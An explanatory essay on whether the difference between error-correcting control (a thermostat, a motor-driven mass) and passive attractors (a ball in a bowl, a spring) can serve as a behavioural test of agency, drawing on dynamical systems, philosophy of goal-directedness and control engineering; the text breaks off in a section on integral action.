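# Error-correcting control and passive attractors: can the difference serve as a test of agency?

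## What do a ball in a bowl and a thermostat have in common?

Many systems return to the same condition after something pushes them away from it. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom, and a room with a thermostat warms up again after someone has left the window open. They return in different ways. Gravity pulls the ball downhill and friction slows it to a stop, but no part of the ball or the bowl measures where the ball is. The thermostat measures the temperature and switches on a heater when the reading is too low, which engineers call error-correcting control. The ball's resting place is a passive attractor, a state that a system reaches through its dynamics alone.

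The distinction matters for defining an agent, which is roughly a thing that pursues goals. Hardly anyone thinks a ball wants to be at the bottom of a bowl, even though returning to a fixed state despite interference looks like a sign of goal pursuit. Philosophers have argued over such cases since at least the 1940s. AI safety researchers have taken up the problem again because they want to tell from a system's behaviour whether it is an agent.

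### Attractors and basins

To describe either system mathematically, one begins with its state space, the set of all conditions it can be in. Two numbers are enough for the ball: its distance $x$ from the lowest point and its velocity $v$. Near the bottom of the bowl the ball approximately obeys

$$m\,\frac{dv}{dt} = -kx - cv,$$

where $m$ is the mass, $k$ grows with the steepness of the sides and $c$ is the strength of the friction. The ball's energy, $\tfrac12 mv^2 + \tfrac12 kx^2$, falls at the rate $cv^2$. It therefore loses energy whenever it moves, and it can only end up motionless at $x = 0$.

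That end point is an attractor, a state or set of states that a system approaches and then stays in. Without friction ($c = 0$), the ball would swing from side to side forever. More generally, conservative systems (those that lose no energy) have no attractors, according to MathWorld's *Attractor*.

An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system ends up in that attractor. *Basin of attraction*, an entry in the Santa Fe Institute's Complexity Explorer glossary, compares it to a drainage basin, in which all surface water flows to the lowest point. The ball's basin contains every combination of position and velocity that does not carry the ball over the rim.

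Mathematicians have more than one formal definition of an attractor. Milnor (1985), in *On the concept of attractor*, defines it as a closed set $A$ that meets two conditions. First, the set of starting states that lead to $A$ must have positive measure, so that a randomly chosen start has some chance of ending there. Second, no smaller closed set may attract the same starting states, apart from a set of measure zero, so that $A$ has no unnecessary parts. The first condition excludes a ball balanced on top of a dome. That ball is also at rest, but almost no other starting state leads there, and the slightest nudge sends it away for good.

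Such a nudge is a perturbation, which is any change an experimenter makes to a system to observe its response. If the perturbed state is still in the basin, the system returns to the attractor.

### Plants and controllers

Suppose the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, the outside air is at 5 °C, and the heater supplies 3,000 watts. With the heater off, the room cools towards 5 °C and stays there, so 5 °C is a passive attractor for the unheated room.

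A thermostat can hold the room near 20 °C by turning the heater on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C. Control engineers call the room the plant, the thing someone wants to control. The thermostat is the controller, which receives information about the plant and acts on the plant. The reference is the value at which the controller is meant to hold the plant, here 20 °C, and the error is the difference between the actual temperature and the reference. The cold air outside is a disturbance, an influence that keeps pushing the plant away from the reference. To hold 20 °C, the heater must supply 1,500 watts on average, so it runs about half the time. If the outside air falls to −5 °C, the room loses 2,500 watts and the heater runs about five-sixths of the time. Below −10 °C, the heater runs constantly and still can't keep the room at 20 °C.

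A thermostat works without any information about the weather. The room's temperature determines what the heater does, and the heater in turn changes the room's temperature. This closed loop is called feedback. A boiler on a timer has no feedback, because it runs for the same hours each day however hot or cold the house is.

The mathematics of attractors also applies to a room with a thermostat's feedback loop. The system's state consists of the temperature and the position of the switch. From any starting temperature, the system ends up in the same cycle, cooling to 19.5 °C and warming back to 20.5 °C. That cycle is an attractor with a very wide basin. If we describe only the states and the rule by which they change, the heated room and the ball are both examples of a system settling into an attractor.

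### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) builds a definition on what the ball and the thermostat have in common. An optimizing system is one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The definition applies to a whole physical system and does not require separating the part that optimizes from the part being optimized.

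Flint's main example is a team of people building a house. If they are sealed in a chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint, the contents of the chamber will evolve towards a configuration that includes a house. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a few walls, the team puts them back the next day. A short program that looks for the square root of two behaves similarly. It starts from a guess $y$ and repeatedly moves it downhill on the function $(y^2-2)^2$. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct for the change and the final answer is the same. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if its data were changed this way.

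The ball in a valley also qualifies, and Flint says so outright. One can move it or change its speed in mid-roll and it still arrives at the bottom, although it will not arrive if one turns it into a cube. The heated room meets the same conditions. Billiard balls in motion do not, because shifting one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not either, since after a small push it simply follows a different orbit. (Elsewhere in the essay Flint gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, which is a kind of attractor. The two remarks conflict, and the verdict that it is no optimizing system is the better one: an orbit without drag is conservative.)

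Flint adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball alone, but the robot would lift the ball over it. The system with the robot withstands more kinds of perturbation, and Flint concludes that the two systems differ in degree, with the ball alone near the weak end of a gradient of robustness.

Robustness is an awkward scale, however. Flint points out that the robot also makes the system more fragile, because one flipped bit in its memory can disable it, whereas no change that small will stop a ball from rolling. A commenter gave the example of a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from almost any starting distribution. By this measure the bar is a more robust optimizer than an AI, because removing a speck of metal doesn't affect it, but removing a speck of the AI's computer may ruin the AI.

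Flint offers two further measures. Duality is how far one can divide a system into an engine and an object of optimization, such as the robot and the ball. Retargetability is the extent to which a microscopic change can give the system a different target while it remains an optimizing system. Reversing a sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point, but no comparable change sends a rolling ball to a new destination. Flint remarks that such changes may point towards something like the concept of an agent. Both measures describe how optimizing systems vary, but neither determines what counts as one. A tree, which grows to full size after losing its branches, counts although it has no separate engine.

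The most substantial criticism, made in a long review beneath Flint's essay, is that the clause about perturbations is redundant, since a push that leaves a system inside its basin cannot keep it from arriving. Without that clause, the reviewer argues, what remains is the textbook notion of an attractor. This is correct if the state includes every physical fact about the system, as it does in Flint's setup. It is less obviously correct if the ball is described by position and velocity alone. A barrier then changes the rule by which the state evolves, rather than the state itself as a shove does, so a basin worked out under the old rule can't be relied on.

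The reviewer's other, more fundamental objection is that the definition leaves out learning. On the reviewer's view, agency is optimization plus learning, so an agent can steer a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. Without the learning requirement, runaway global warming would count as an optimizer of temperature. Flint conceded a related point when asked whether a black hole at the centre of a galaxy turns the galaxy into an optimizing system. Flint answered that it does, that it is much like a ball rolling down a hill, and that the definition is therefore not yet a good definition of agency.

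Another commenter tried to identify the agent by comparing a system with and without it. On this test, an object solves a task if adding it to its surroundings turns them into an optimizing system for that task. The thermostat passes, since the room goes cold without it. The bowl also passes, since placing it under a marble that would otherwise roll off the table gives the marble a target to return to.

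### The agent-like structure problem

These difficulties bear on an open question in the theory of agents, whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Scott Garrabrant raised it in 2019, according to *Agent structure problem*, a summary by the research group Dovetail. John Wentworth restated it in 2022 as the agent-like structure problem. He asked whether a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small part of their state space very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, adds a third component, some representation of the system's values, which selects among the outcomes that the model predicts. If the answer is yes, observers could put a lower bound on how agentic an AI system is without examining its internals. If it is no, Dovetail notes, there could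 be reliable and widely capable systems that are not agents, and these might be safer to build.

The problem is not yet a mathematical conjecture, because its main terms lack agreed definitions. Altair explains two ways a careless definition can fail. If the environments are too simple, a crude rule succeeds in all of them; for example, following the left-hand wall solves every maze without loops. And a lookup table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations can reproduce any finite stretch of good behaviour. Such a table has no meaningful structure, but it is enormous. With ten possible observations at each step, the sequences of twenty steps alone take up $10^{20}$ rows. Altair therefore proposes to limit the length of a policy's description (a policy is the rule that turns what a system observes and remembers into actions) and to ask how much agent structure must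 be present as the demands on performance rise.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gives a partial result, proving that a system needs predictive internal memory to achieve low average regret on certain families of prediction tasks. In another partial result, *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* treats policies as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and tests them in ever larger environments. A lookup table eventually runs out of rows and falls back on a default action, so in the long run its performance grows no faster than that of a policy that always does the same thing. Any policy whose performance grows faster must contain at least two distinct loops that sort inputs towards different actions. The post describes this as a long way from agency, and even a rule that turns a heater on after every low reading and off after every high one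 has both loops.

The ball shows why the choice of behavioural criterion matters. If "agent-like behaviour" means being an optimizing system in Flint's sense, the ball refutes the claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, since it behaves as required and has no model of anything. This refutation teaches us little, because nobody thought the ball was planning. If we instead count as agent-like only the behaviour that an agent-like architecture alone can produce, the claim is true by definition and teaches us just as little. Wentworth's requirement that the system steer distant things does not obviously help either, since a black hole gathers in matter from far away, as a reader of that proposal observed. A useful criterion would have to exclude the ball and the black hole while referring only to what an observer can see a system do.

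A thermostat has a part that receives information about the room and acts on it, and a ball in a bowl has no such part. The thermostat does no planning, and whether it is an agent is a separate question. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, puts it at the low end of a scale of agency that rises through chess engines to human beings. How does correcting an error differ in principle from settling into a state? Can an experimenter detect the difference by pushing on a system and watching what it does?

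## How have philosophers separated pursuing a goal from settling into a state?

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. If nothing is in the way, both move more or less straight towards what attracts them. If a card blocks the filings, they press against it and stay there, but if a wall blocks Romeo, he climbs it or finds a way round. James wrote that with the filings "the path is fixed" and whether they arrive depends on accidents, while with Romeo the end is fixed and the path can change indefinitely.

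The ball in a bowl is like the filings, since a barrier across the slope stops it. The thermostat is harder to classify. When someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer and the room stays near 20 °C, so the thermostat can overcome one kind of obstacle. But it has only one way to warm the room. If the heater breaks, the switch stays closed and the room goes cold, much as the filings stay pressed against the card. The ball also recovers from some interference, because it rolls back after a push. Romeo can choose between means, but neither the ball nor the thermostat can, so James's contrast does not yet distinguish the thermostat from the ball.

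From the 1940s onwards, several philosophers and scientists looked for a sharper criterion that would describe goals in purely causal terms, without appealing to minds or to a future state that acts on the present. The philosopher Ernest Nagel named this approach the system-property theory. As Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness*, under this theory whether a system has a goal depends on how it works now, not on its history or its designer's intentions. A thermostat that came together by accident would have a goal just as a factory-made one would.

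### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed in 1943 that all goal-directed behaviour depends on negative feedback, in which signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way and so reduce the error. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) discuss the example of a torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship and turns its rudder when the ship moves. The thermostat also fits the description, with the thermometer's reading as the signal, but the ball does not because it receives no signal.

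That looks like the right result, but it depends on the word "signal". If negative feedback only means that a deviation sets off changes that reduce it, the ball has negative feedback too, because gravity pulls it back harder the farther it is up the side. Some authors use the term that loosely. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) gives the example of predators that multiply, eat up their prey, and then decline in number. To exclude the ball, one has to explain why the thermometer's reading is a signal and the slope under the ball is merely a cause.

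Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Richard Braithwaite in 1953 focused on behaviour instead of mechanism. Sommerhoff required a system to adapt its behaviour flexibly to reach its target, and Braithwaite required it to move towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. Later writers usually name two properties, plasticity and persistence. In Tugby's formulation, a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is persistent if it compensates for interference, within a certain range, to stay on course. A falcon is plastic because it heads for its prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it changes its flight when the prey moves.

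The thermostat is plastic and persistent with respect to 20 °C. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the ball is also plastic and persistent with respect to the bottom of the bowl. One could object that rolling back is not a compensatory change that the system makes, but then the word "compensatory" already contains the distinction that the definition was supposed to supply. Nagel conceded that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium is plastic and persistent, which critics call the problem of overbreadth.

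A defender could accept that balls and pendulums have goals. Nagel rejected this because a term that applies to almost everything no longer distinguishes anything. Bedau adds that this view would assign the wrong goals to broken systems. For example, if the thermostat's switch jams "on" when the outside air is at 5 °C, the 3,000-watt heater warms the room to 35 °C, and the room returns to 35 °C after someone briefly opens a window. We would then have to say that the broken thermostat has a new goal.

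### Nagel's independent parts

Nagel tried to exclude the ball by requiring that the variables controlling goal-directed behaviour be independent, so that within certain limits any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The ball's displacement $x$ and the pull that brings it back, about $-kx$, are not independent. When the ball is 5 cm up the side, gravity and the shape of the bowl fix the pull at that instant.

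Nagel contrasted this with the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine with two spinning arms. The arms spread apart as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. The two are related only because someone connected them, not because of a law of nature. The thermostat passes for the same reason. If someone moves it to the next room, the heater can be on or off at any temperature.

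Bedau examines six readings of Nagel's condition and finds fault with all of them. If the condition only requires two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band satisfies it, because the air temperature changes the band's length and does not depend on gravity. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet satisfies it. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the steel pendulum, since gravity and magnetism are not coordinated, but it would also exclude a standard example of a goal-directed system, the one that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, and each responds only to the concentration in the blood. Requiring complicated causal connections also fails, because one can complicate a pendulum as much as one likes, and Bedau imagines one whose length depends on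 the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Nagel's discussion of pendulums suggests that the restoring forces must be independent of the deflecting ones. Taken literally, this requirement excludes every working regulator, since a regulator matches its correction to the deviation. Nagel therefore made an exception for a match that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that a bowl also brings about such a match. Smashing the bowl ends the match, just as disconnecting the governor does in a regulator.

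The two cases differ slightly, because an unhitched governor's arms still have some spread, whereas a smashed bowl leaves no pull towards the centre. Nagel could require each part to keep a state of its own after disconnection, which would rule out the ball but not a weight on a spring. An unhooked spring still has a length, and that length no longer depends on the weight's position. Yet a weight on a spring seems no more goal-directed than a ball in a bowl.

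In 1974 the biologist Ernst Mayr drew the line differently, calling a process teleomatic if natural laws alone govern it and teleonomic if an internal program directs it. The ball's descent is teleomatic. Whether a thermostat's behaviour is teleonomic depends on how broadly one defines "program". A setting of 20 °C and a switching rule might count as a very short program, but one can also describe the device as a metal strip that bends when it warms up, obeying natural laws just as the ball does. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, object to Mayr's requirement for another reason. A genetic program directs song in some bird species, while in others the young learn it. Biologists should find out which is true of a species by studying it, but a definition that required a genetic program would decide the question in advance.

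Bedau concludes that no condition on causal workings will succeed, because what the ball lacks is value. An animal might have an organ of balance made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The marble would move exactly as it would in a kitchen bowl, but its return to the centre would benefit the animal and contribute to its goal of staying upright. If this is right, pushing the marble cannot reveal whether it serves a goal, since it would respond the same way in both places. This is a serious argument against defining goals by dynamics. It is weaker against the distinction between controllers and passive attractors, because a thermostat has a sensor and a switch whether or not anyone benefits from the heat.

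### Goals that a system never reaches

People also search for things that do not exist, such as the Holy Grail. According to Lee and McShea, Israel Scheffler used such cases against the feedback criterion in 1959, since a nonexistent object cannot emit a signal. A defender can answer that the signal need not come from the goal. A thermostat set to 20 °C, for example, responds to the difference between its setting and a reading from the room. A knight could likewise compare each cup he finds with a description of the Grail. But this answer places a representation of the goal inside the system, and Tugby finds it hard to see how very simple goal-directed systems could literally have representations.

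Douglas Ehring raised a related difficulty for Nagel in 1984. Nagel required that a goal-directed system be able to adjust its parts until they achieve the goal. If the goal is impossible, no adjustment can achieve it, so by Nagel's definition nobody can pursue it. But people spent centuries trying to square the circle with ruler and compass, which is impossible, and they were certainly pursuing a goal.

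Tugby treats such cases as examples of a general problem of failure. Braithwaite and others identified a system's goals by observing which outcomes it achieves over many trials, despite interference. This leaves out systems that seldom or never succeed, such as a machine whose feedback always makes it overshoot its target. But if success isn't required, it becomes unclear what the goal is. Scheffler's example was a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat may be waiting for a mouse, but its crouching is equally consistent with waiting for a bird.

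The thermostat presents the same difficulty. Suppose someone sets it to 60 °C. The heater can only keep the room 30 degrees warmer than the outside air, so it runs constantly and the room settles at 35 °C. The room with the jammed switch does exactly the same. A complete record of both temperatures would not show which room has a working controller.

The obvious remedy is to ask what each system would do in other circumstances. If someone insulated both rooms to halve the heat loss, the room with the jammed switch would warm to 65 °C, but the working thermostat would hold its room at about 60 °C. Similarly, we can say the cat is after a mouse because it would have pursued a mouse if one had appeared. Such statements about what would have happened are called counterfactuals. Tugby thinks they give the system-property theory its best chance, because they avoid words like "goal" and "intention"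 but can still specify a goal that a system never reaches.

### Why counterfactuals run into trouble

Philosophers had already tried to analyse dispositions in this way. A disposition is a property such as fragility, which a glass has even if nobody ever drops it. On the simple analysis, a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Tugby's main observation is that the counterexamples to such analyses have close counterparts in the older literature on goals.

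C. B. Martin described one kind of counterexample in 1994, in which a machine cuts the power to a live wire the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live even though no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Philosophers call such an interference a fink. Scheffler's cat had been waiting for a mouse even if its owner offers it salmon as soon as one appears and it loses interest in the mouse.

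David Lewis responded in 1997 by limiting the analysis to cases in which the thing keeps, for long enough, the internal property that underlies its disposition. This excludes cases in which the cat's state of mind changes, so the salmon no longer matters. But other counterexamples leave the internal property alone. A pile of uranium above its critical mass is disposed to undergo a runaway chain reaction, but boron rods, an example of an antidote, prevent the reaction by absorbing the radiation without changing the uranium. There are also mimickers. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but would still break if struck, because a bystander who hates the noise it makes would tear it apart.

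Ehring describes a bird of prey that systematically misjudges its attack and wounds its prey instead of killing it. If we judge the bird's goal by what it would do across a range of circumstances, its goal is to wound. Tugby notes that the case also works with an antidote, such as misleading shadows in the bird's surroundings that spoil an attack that would otherwise kill. Scheffler had a similar worry about a crouching cat. The cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but that does not mean it was crouching there for cream.

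In 1976, Andrew Woodfield considered adding the proviso that the behaviour would have reached its end if no obstacles had been present. This needs an account of what an obstacle is, but nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is just anything that prevents the outcome, the proviso means only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it. Tugby does not claim to have shown that every counterfactual analysis must fail, but explores the alternative that goal-directedness is a real power of certain complex systems, and that the counterfactuals are true because of it. A power is directed at an outcome even if the outcome never occurs, so failure to reach a goal is no longer a puzzle, although Tugby admits that impossible goals may still be one.

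These arguments apply to any test that works by perturbation, because perturbing a system makes the "if" part of a counterfactual true so that we can see what follows. Suppose an experimenter insulates the room whose thermostat is set to 60 °C, and a safety fuse melts when the air reaches 50 °C. The heater stops and the room cools as if it had never had a controller. Conversely, if a caretaker turned off the jammed heater at the mains whenever the room reached 60 °C, the room would appear to have a working thermostat. An experimenter has to check afterwards that the perturbation has not damaged the system, and make sure that nothing outside the system is doing the correcting.

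With such precautions, experimenters can test for goal-directedness without a watertight definition. Manufacturers test whether cups are fragile by dropping them, although philosophers have no agreed analysis of fragility. Similarly, on the powers view, counterfactuals can be symptoms of goal-directedness even though they do not define it. On one proposal about dispositions, a thing need only respond in a suitable proportion of cases, and experimenters can estimate a proportion, as Lee and McShea do in their numerical measures of persistence and plasticity. The cat's goal is harder to identify. Offering it a mouse and a bowl of cream together would show which it prefers, but it might prefer the cream and still have been waiting for a mouse.

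### Goals as far-from-equilibrium attractors

Francis Heylighen, who works in the cybernetic tradition, thinks the concept of an attractor already contains most of what these philosophers were looking for. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2023), he defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system and argues that all the traditional criteria for goal-directedness follow from this definition.

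Every starting state in a basin of attraction leads to the same attractor, by one route or another. This gives the system plasticity, and also equifinality, the property of reaching one end from many beginnings. The system is persistent because it still reaches the attractor after a push that leaves it inside the basin. Since the deviation dies away, its overall effect is to reduce itself, which is negative feedback in the loose sense. The state of the system includes the states of all its parts, so the parts move towards the attractor together, which gives concerted action, in which many parts contribute to one result.

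The definition requires no conscious intention and no influence from the future. Heylighen also explains how goals could arise before there were designers or organisms, arguing that sufficiently resilient attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions. Busseniers and colleagues give a minimal example in which substance $a$ turns into $b$, $b$ turns into $c$, and $c$ turns back into $b$. Whatever the starting amounts, $a$ disappears while $b$ and $c$ continue to replace each other. Heylighen regards larger self-maintaining networks as an abstract model of the first goal-directed systems, and so of the origin of life. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also treat goals as attractors, though as transient ones within an organism's self-maintenance.

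The words "far from equilibrium" are there to exclude the ball. A system is at equilibrium in this sense if it can remain as it is without any flow of energy. The ball stays at the bottom of the bowl without any supply of energy, but the thermostat's room goes cold if someone cuts the power. In *Goal-directedness*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn describe the contrast in terms of effort. A stable system returns to its equilibrium without doing any work, but a goal-directed system must actively intervene to maintain a state that would otherwise not be an equilibrium.

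The condition excludes the ball, but it is still too broad. It admits a candle flame, which exists only while it consumes wax and oxygen, and which straightens after a light breath of air bends it. It also admits a whirlpool in a draining bath, which needs a continual supply of water but which Bedau uses as an example of something with no interests of its own. *Dissipation + Utilization = Self-Organization* describes structures of this general kind, which persist by using up energy, as ubiquitous on earth and throughout the cosmos.

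Heylighen could reply that the definition allows for degrees, so a candle flame, which one strong breath puts out, might have a goal only to a very small extent. But some whirlpools are extremely resilient. Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm wider than the earth, has lasted well over a century. Emphasizing active intervention does not clearly rule out the flame either, because the flame melts the wax that feeds it, and one could call that an intervention. Busseniers and colleagues also contrast a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows, with a sailing boat, which can zigzag against the wind. This captures something important, but both get their energy from the wind. The boat differs from the leaf because a sailor knows where it is and adjusts the sail.

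A supply of energy does not distinguish error-correcting control from a passive attractor, although a controller that acts on a room needs one. The room with the jammed switch is the clearest example. It is far from equilibrium and returns to 35 °C from any starting temperature, yet it has no working controller. It even uses twice as much energy as the room at 20 °C, where the heater runs only half the time.

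Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, object that Heylighen's restriction also excludes too much. They study Lenia, a computer simulation in which patterns on a grid keep their shape as they move. Three of the four patterns they tested turn away from regions that give them no information. Lenia's rules contain nothing that corresponds to energy, so being far from equilibrium has no clear meaning there. Cool and colleagues suggest placing all such systems on one spectrum according to the geometry of their attractors and basins, with the ball in the bowl at the simple end. They leave open whether geometry alone is enough to measure goal-directedness.

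Another option is to keep the energy condition and add to it, as *Bridging the Gap* (2025) does. On its account, goals arise when a system far from equilibrium acquires reliable information about its environment and uses it in a control architecture that keeps the system viable. A whirlpool and the room with the jammed switch would both have difficulty meeting the information requirement. The working thermostat uses information but would fail because it does nothing to preserve itself. More importantly, this account treats information and control as separate ingredients, whereas Heylighen argued that an attractor makes them unnecessary.

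### The ability to make mistakes

Hill and colleagues think earlier accounts left out the fact that goal-directed activities can go wrong. An organism's action can be late, misplaced or too weak, and these are failures by a standard set by what the organism needs to do in its environment. The standard does not presuppose consciousness or intention. One of their main examples is blood clotting, which does not involve a brain.

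Clotting prevents dangerous blood loss after an injury. Platelets, the small blood cells that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids that repeats along collagen, a protein they meet when the wall of a blood vessel is damaged. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker, a physical thing that indicates the presence of something else that may require action. Because platelets respond to the marker and not to the injury, they can make a mistake. A fatty deposit in an artery with no wound can carry the same sequence, and the platelets then start a clot that can block the artery.

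Markers can also end an action. Nutrients from a meal take hours to reach the body's tissues, so an animal that ate until they arrived would eat far too much. Mammals stop earlier, partly because the stomach has stretched. Deception also depends on markers. The Venus flytrap attracts flies with an odour that resembles food. Hill and colleagues stress that a marker's physical form is arbitrary. A very different molecule would work just as well if it reliably accompanied injuries, while a slight variant that did not accompany them could be fatal.

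The thermostat's marker in this sense is the temperature of its own sensor, which normally indicates the temperature of the room. Someone who puts a lamp beside the sensor can keep the heater off while the room freezes. The ball has no such marker. An experimenter can move the ball or reshape the bowl, but cannot fake a stand-in for the bottom, because the ball does not respond to one. If the ball comes to rest in a dent halfway up the side, the dent is just another resting place.

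The ability to make mistakes may not work as a purely behavioural criterion. Platelets go through the same steps on a fatty deposit as in a wound, and calling one of these a mistake requires knowing what clotting is for. An organism's standard comes from survival, at least for the goals that Hill and colleagues discuss, while a thermostat's comes from the people who want a warm room. Warming the thermostat's sensor with a lamp can show that the thermostat relies on it, but not that 20 °C is the right temperature.

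Hill and colleagues also separate goal-directedness from feedback, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had linked. Eating does involve feedback, since the stretching of the stomach signals the progress of a meal to the brain. Clotting also has to stop at the right time, but Hill and colleagues doubt that it stops because of feedback about whether the clot has worked. If they are right, some goal-directed processes run without correcting their errors, and a test for error-correcting control would miss them.

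## Can a spring and a controller behave identically?

Take a 1 kg mass on a frictionless horizontal track and connect it to a wall with a spring and a damper, a device that resists motion in proportion to speed. Let $x$ be the mass's displacement in metres from its resting point, $v$ its velocity, and $d$ any outside force in newtons. If the spring's stiffness is 4 N/m and the damper's strength is 4 N s/m, Newton's second law gives

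$$x'' + 4x' + 4x = d.$$

Now replace the spring and damper with a position sensor, a small computer and a motor. The computer estimates the velocity from the sensor's readings and commands the motor to push with a force of $-4x-4v$. This is error-correcting control with a reference of $x=0$, and it gives exactly the same equation of motion. If someone pulls either mass 1 m to the right and lets go, it follows

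$$x(t) = (1+2t)\,e^{-2t}.$$

Each mass is 41 cm from the resting point after one second, 9 cm after two and 2 cm after three. An observer can't tell from the return which mass has the motor. Trying a different push wouldn't help, because both masses follow the same equation and so move the same way under any force $d(t)$.

Robot designers use this equivalence. In *Impedance and Interaction Control*, Hogan and Buerger (2005) describe a method in which motors pull a robot's hand towards a target as a damped spring would. They write that, to the extent that the imitation is exact, the robot behaves just as it would with a real spring and damper. Engineers have used the method in physiotherapy robots, which patients need to be able to push against safely.

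Willems (1997), in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback*, goes further and counts a spring and damper as a controller. His example is the automatic door closer, an ordinary piece of control engineering that has a spring to shut the door and a damper to stop it banging, but no sensor or motor. The door and the closer play symmetric physical roles, although one could describe the door's angle as a measurement and the closer's force as the response. Willems concludes that we can tell which of the two is the controller only by knowing how they came to be combined.

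On a narrower definition, a controller must have a part that receives information, so the door closer is not a controller. Willems's own account of logic devices supports this distinction. Imposing a voltage on an amplifier's output does not produce the corresponding input, whereas imposing either a force or a displacement on a spring produces the other. But this one-way relation is in the motor's wiring, and an observer can't detect it from the motion of the mass.

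### A constant push

If a steady 2 N force now pushes each mass to the right, both come to rest at $x = 0.5$, where the restoring force of $4 \times 0.5$ newtons balances the push. The motor's computer keeps registering an error of half a metre but never removes it.

A motor that responded ten times as strongly to displacement would reduce the offset to 5 cm, but so would a spring ten times as stiff. Strong responses can also make a system unstable. In an example from Åström and Murray's *Feedback Systems* (2020), a controller that responds only to the present error leaves 50% of it uncorrected at a gain of 1 and 17% at a gain of 5, but the system becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

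One could instead add a constant $-2$ N to the motor's command. Early industrial controllers had a setting for this, which operators adjusted by hand. With the constant added, the mass would rest at zero while the push lasted but move to $x=-0.5$ when the push stopped. Moving the spring's anchor half a metre to the left has the same effect.

No continuous force law that uses only the current position and velocity can make the mass settle at zero against two different constant pushes. Suppose the spring or motor exerts a force $F(x,v)$, and the mass settles at zero despite a constant push $d_1$, so that $x$ and $v$ both tend to zero. Because $F$ is continuous, the acceleration of the 1 kg mass tends to $F(0,0)+d_1$. This limit must be zero, because otherwise the velocity would keep growing in one direction and the mass would not settle. Therefore $F(0,0)=-d_1$. If the mass also settled at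 zero despite a different constant push $d_2$, the same argument would give $F(0,0)=-d_2$, which is impossible because a function can't have two values at one point.

The proof applies equally to curved springs, odd-shaped bowls and motors whose computers have no memory.

### Switches, grooves and dry friction

The proof fails if the force can jump. Suppose the motor pushes left with 3 N whenever the mass is to the right of zero and right with 3 N whenever it is to the left, and also supplies the damping force $-4v$. With the 2 N push included, the net force apart from damping is 1 N leftwards when the mass is to the right of zero and 5 N rightwards when it is to the left, so the mass returns to zero from both sides. As it approaches zero, the motor switches faster and faster and pushes left five-sixths of the time, which makes its average force $-2$ N. According to *Analysis of explicit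 and implicit discrete-time equivalent-control based sliding mode controllers* (2013), the general requirement is that the switching force be larger than the largest disturbance.

A household thermostat compensates for changes in the weather in the same way, and its only record of past errors is the position of its switch.

Rapid switching wears out machinery and wastes energy, so engineers often smooth the jump, which brings the offset back. Ruderman and Efimov (2025), in *Regularization of non-overshooting quasi-continuous sliding mode control for chattering suppression at equilibrium*, study a control law for a unit mass that is discontinuous only at the origin and holds the mass there against any disturbance below a known limit. They then make the law continuous within a small distance $\mu$ of the target. Under a constant disturbance $d$, the mass then settles at $\mu d/\gamma$, where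 $\gamma$ is the strength of the control. With $\gamma=100$, $\mu=0.01$ and $d=10$, the offset is only 0.001, but it is proportional to the disturbance, as a spring's offset is.

A mass can hold zero against various constant pushes without a controller. Cortés (2009), in *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, gives the example of a spring that pulls with the same force however far the mass has moved, and with no force at zero. A tiny marble in a V-shaped groove is subject to much the same kind of force, since the slope is equally steep all the way up. Any sideways push too weak to drive the marble up the slope leaves it exactly at the bottom, so the groove does what the switching motor does without a sensor.

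Dry friction can also hold a position exactly. When a block rests on a rough surface, friction cancels any sideways push up to a maximum. If the maximum is 3 N, a 2 N push in either direction does not move the block. But friction does not restore a position, so a block moved 10 cm to the side stays there. If the spring and damper hold a mass on such a surface, the mass can stick anywhere within 0.75 m of zero, where the spring's pull is below 3 N. Ruderman (2020), in *Stick-slip and convergence of feedback-controlled systems with Coulomb friction*, derives the same range for a motor that responds only to position and velocity.

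### A controller that adds up its errors

The proof also doesn't cover a controller that has memory. Suppose the computer keeps a running total $z$ of the error, so that $z' = x$, and commands the force $-4x-4v-z$. Engineers call the new term integral action, and here its gain is 1. Most industrial controllers have it. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID, which combines responses to the present error, its running total and its rate of change.

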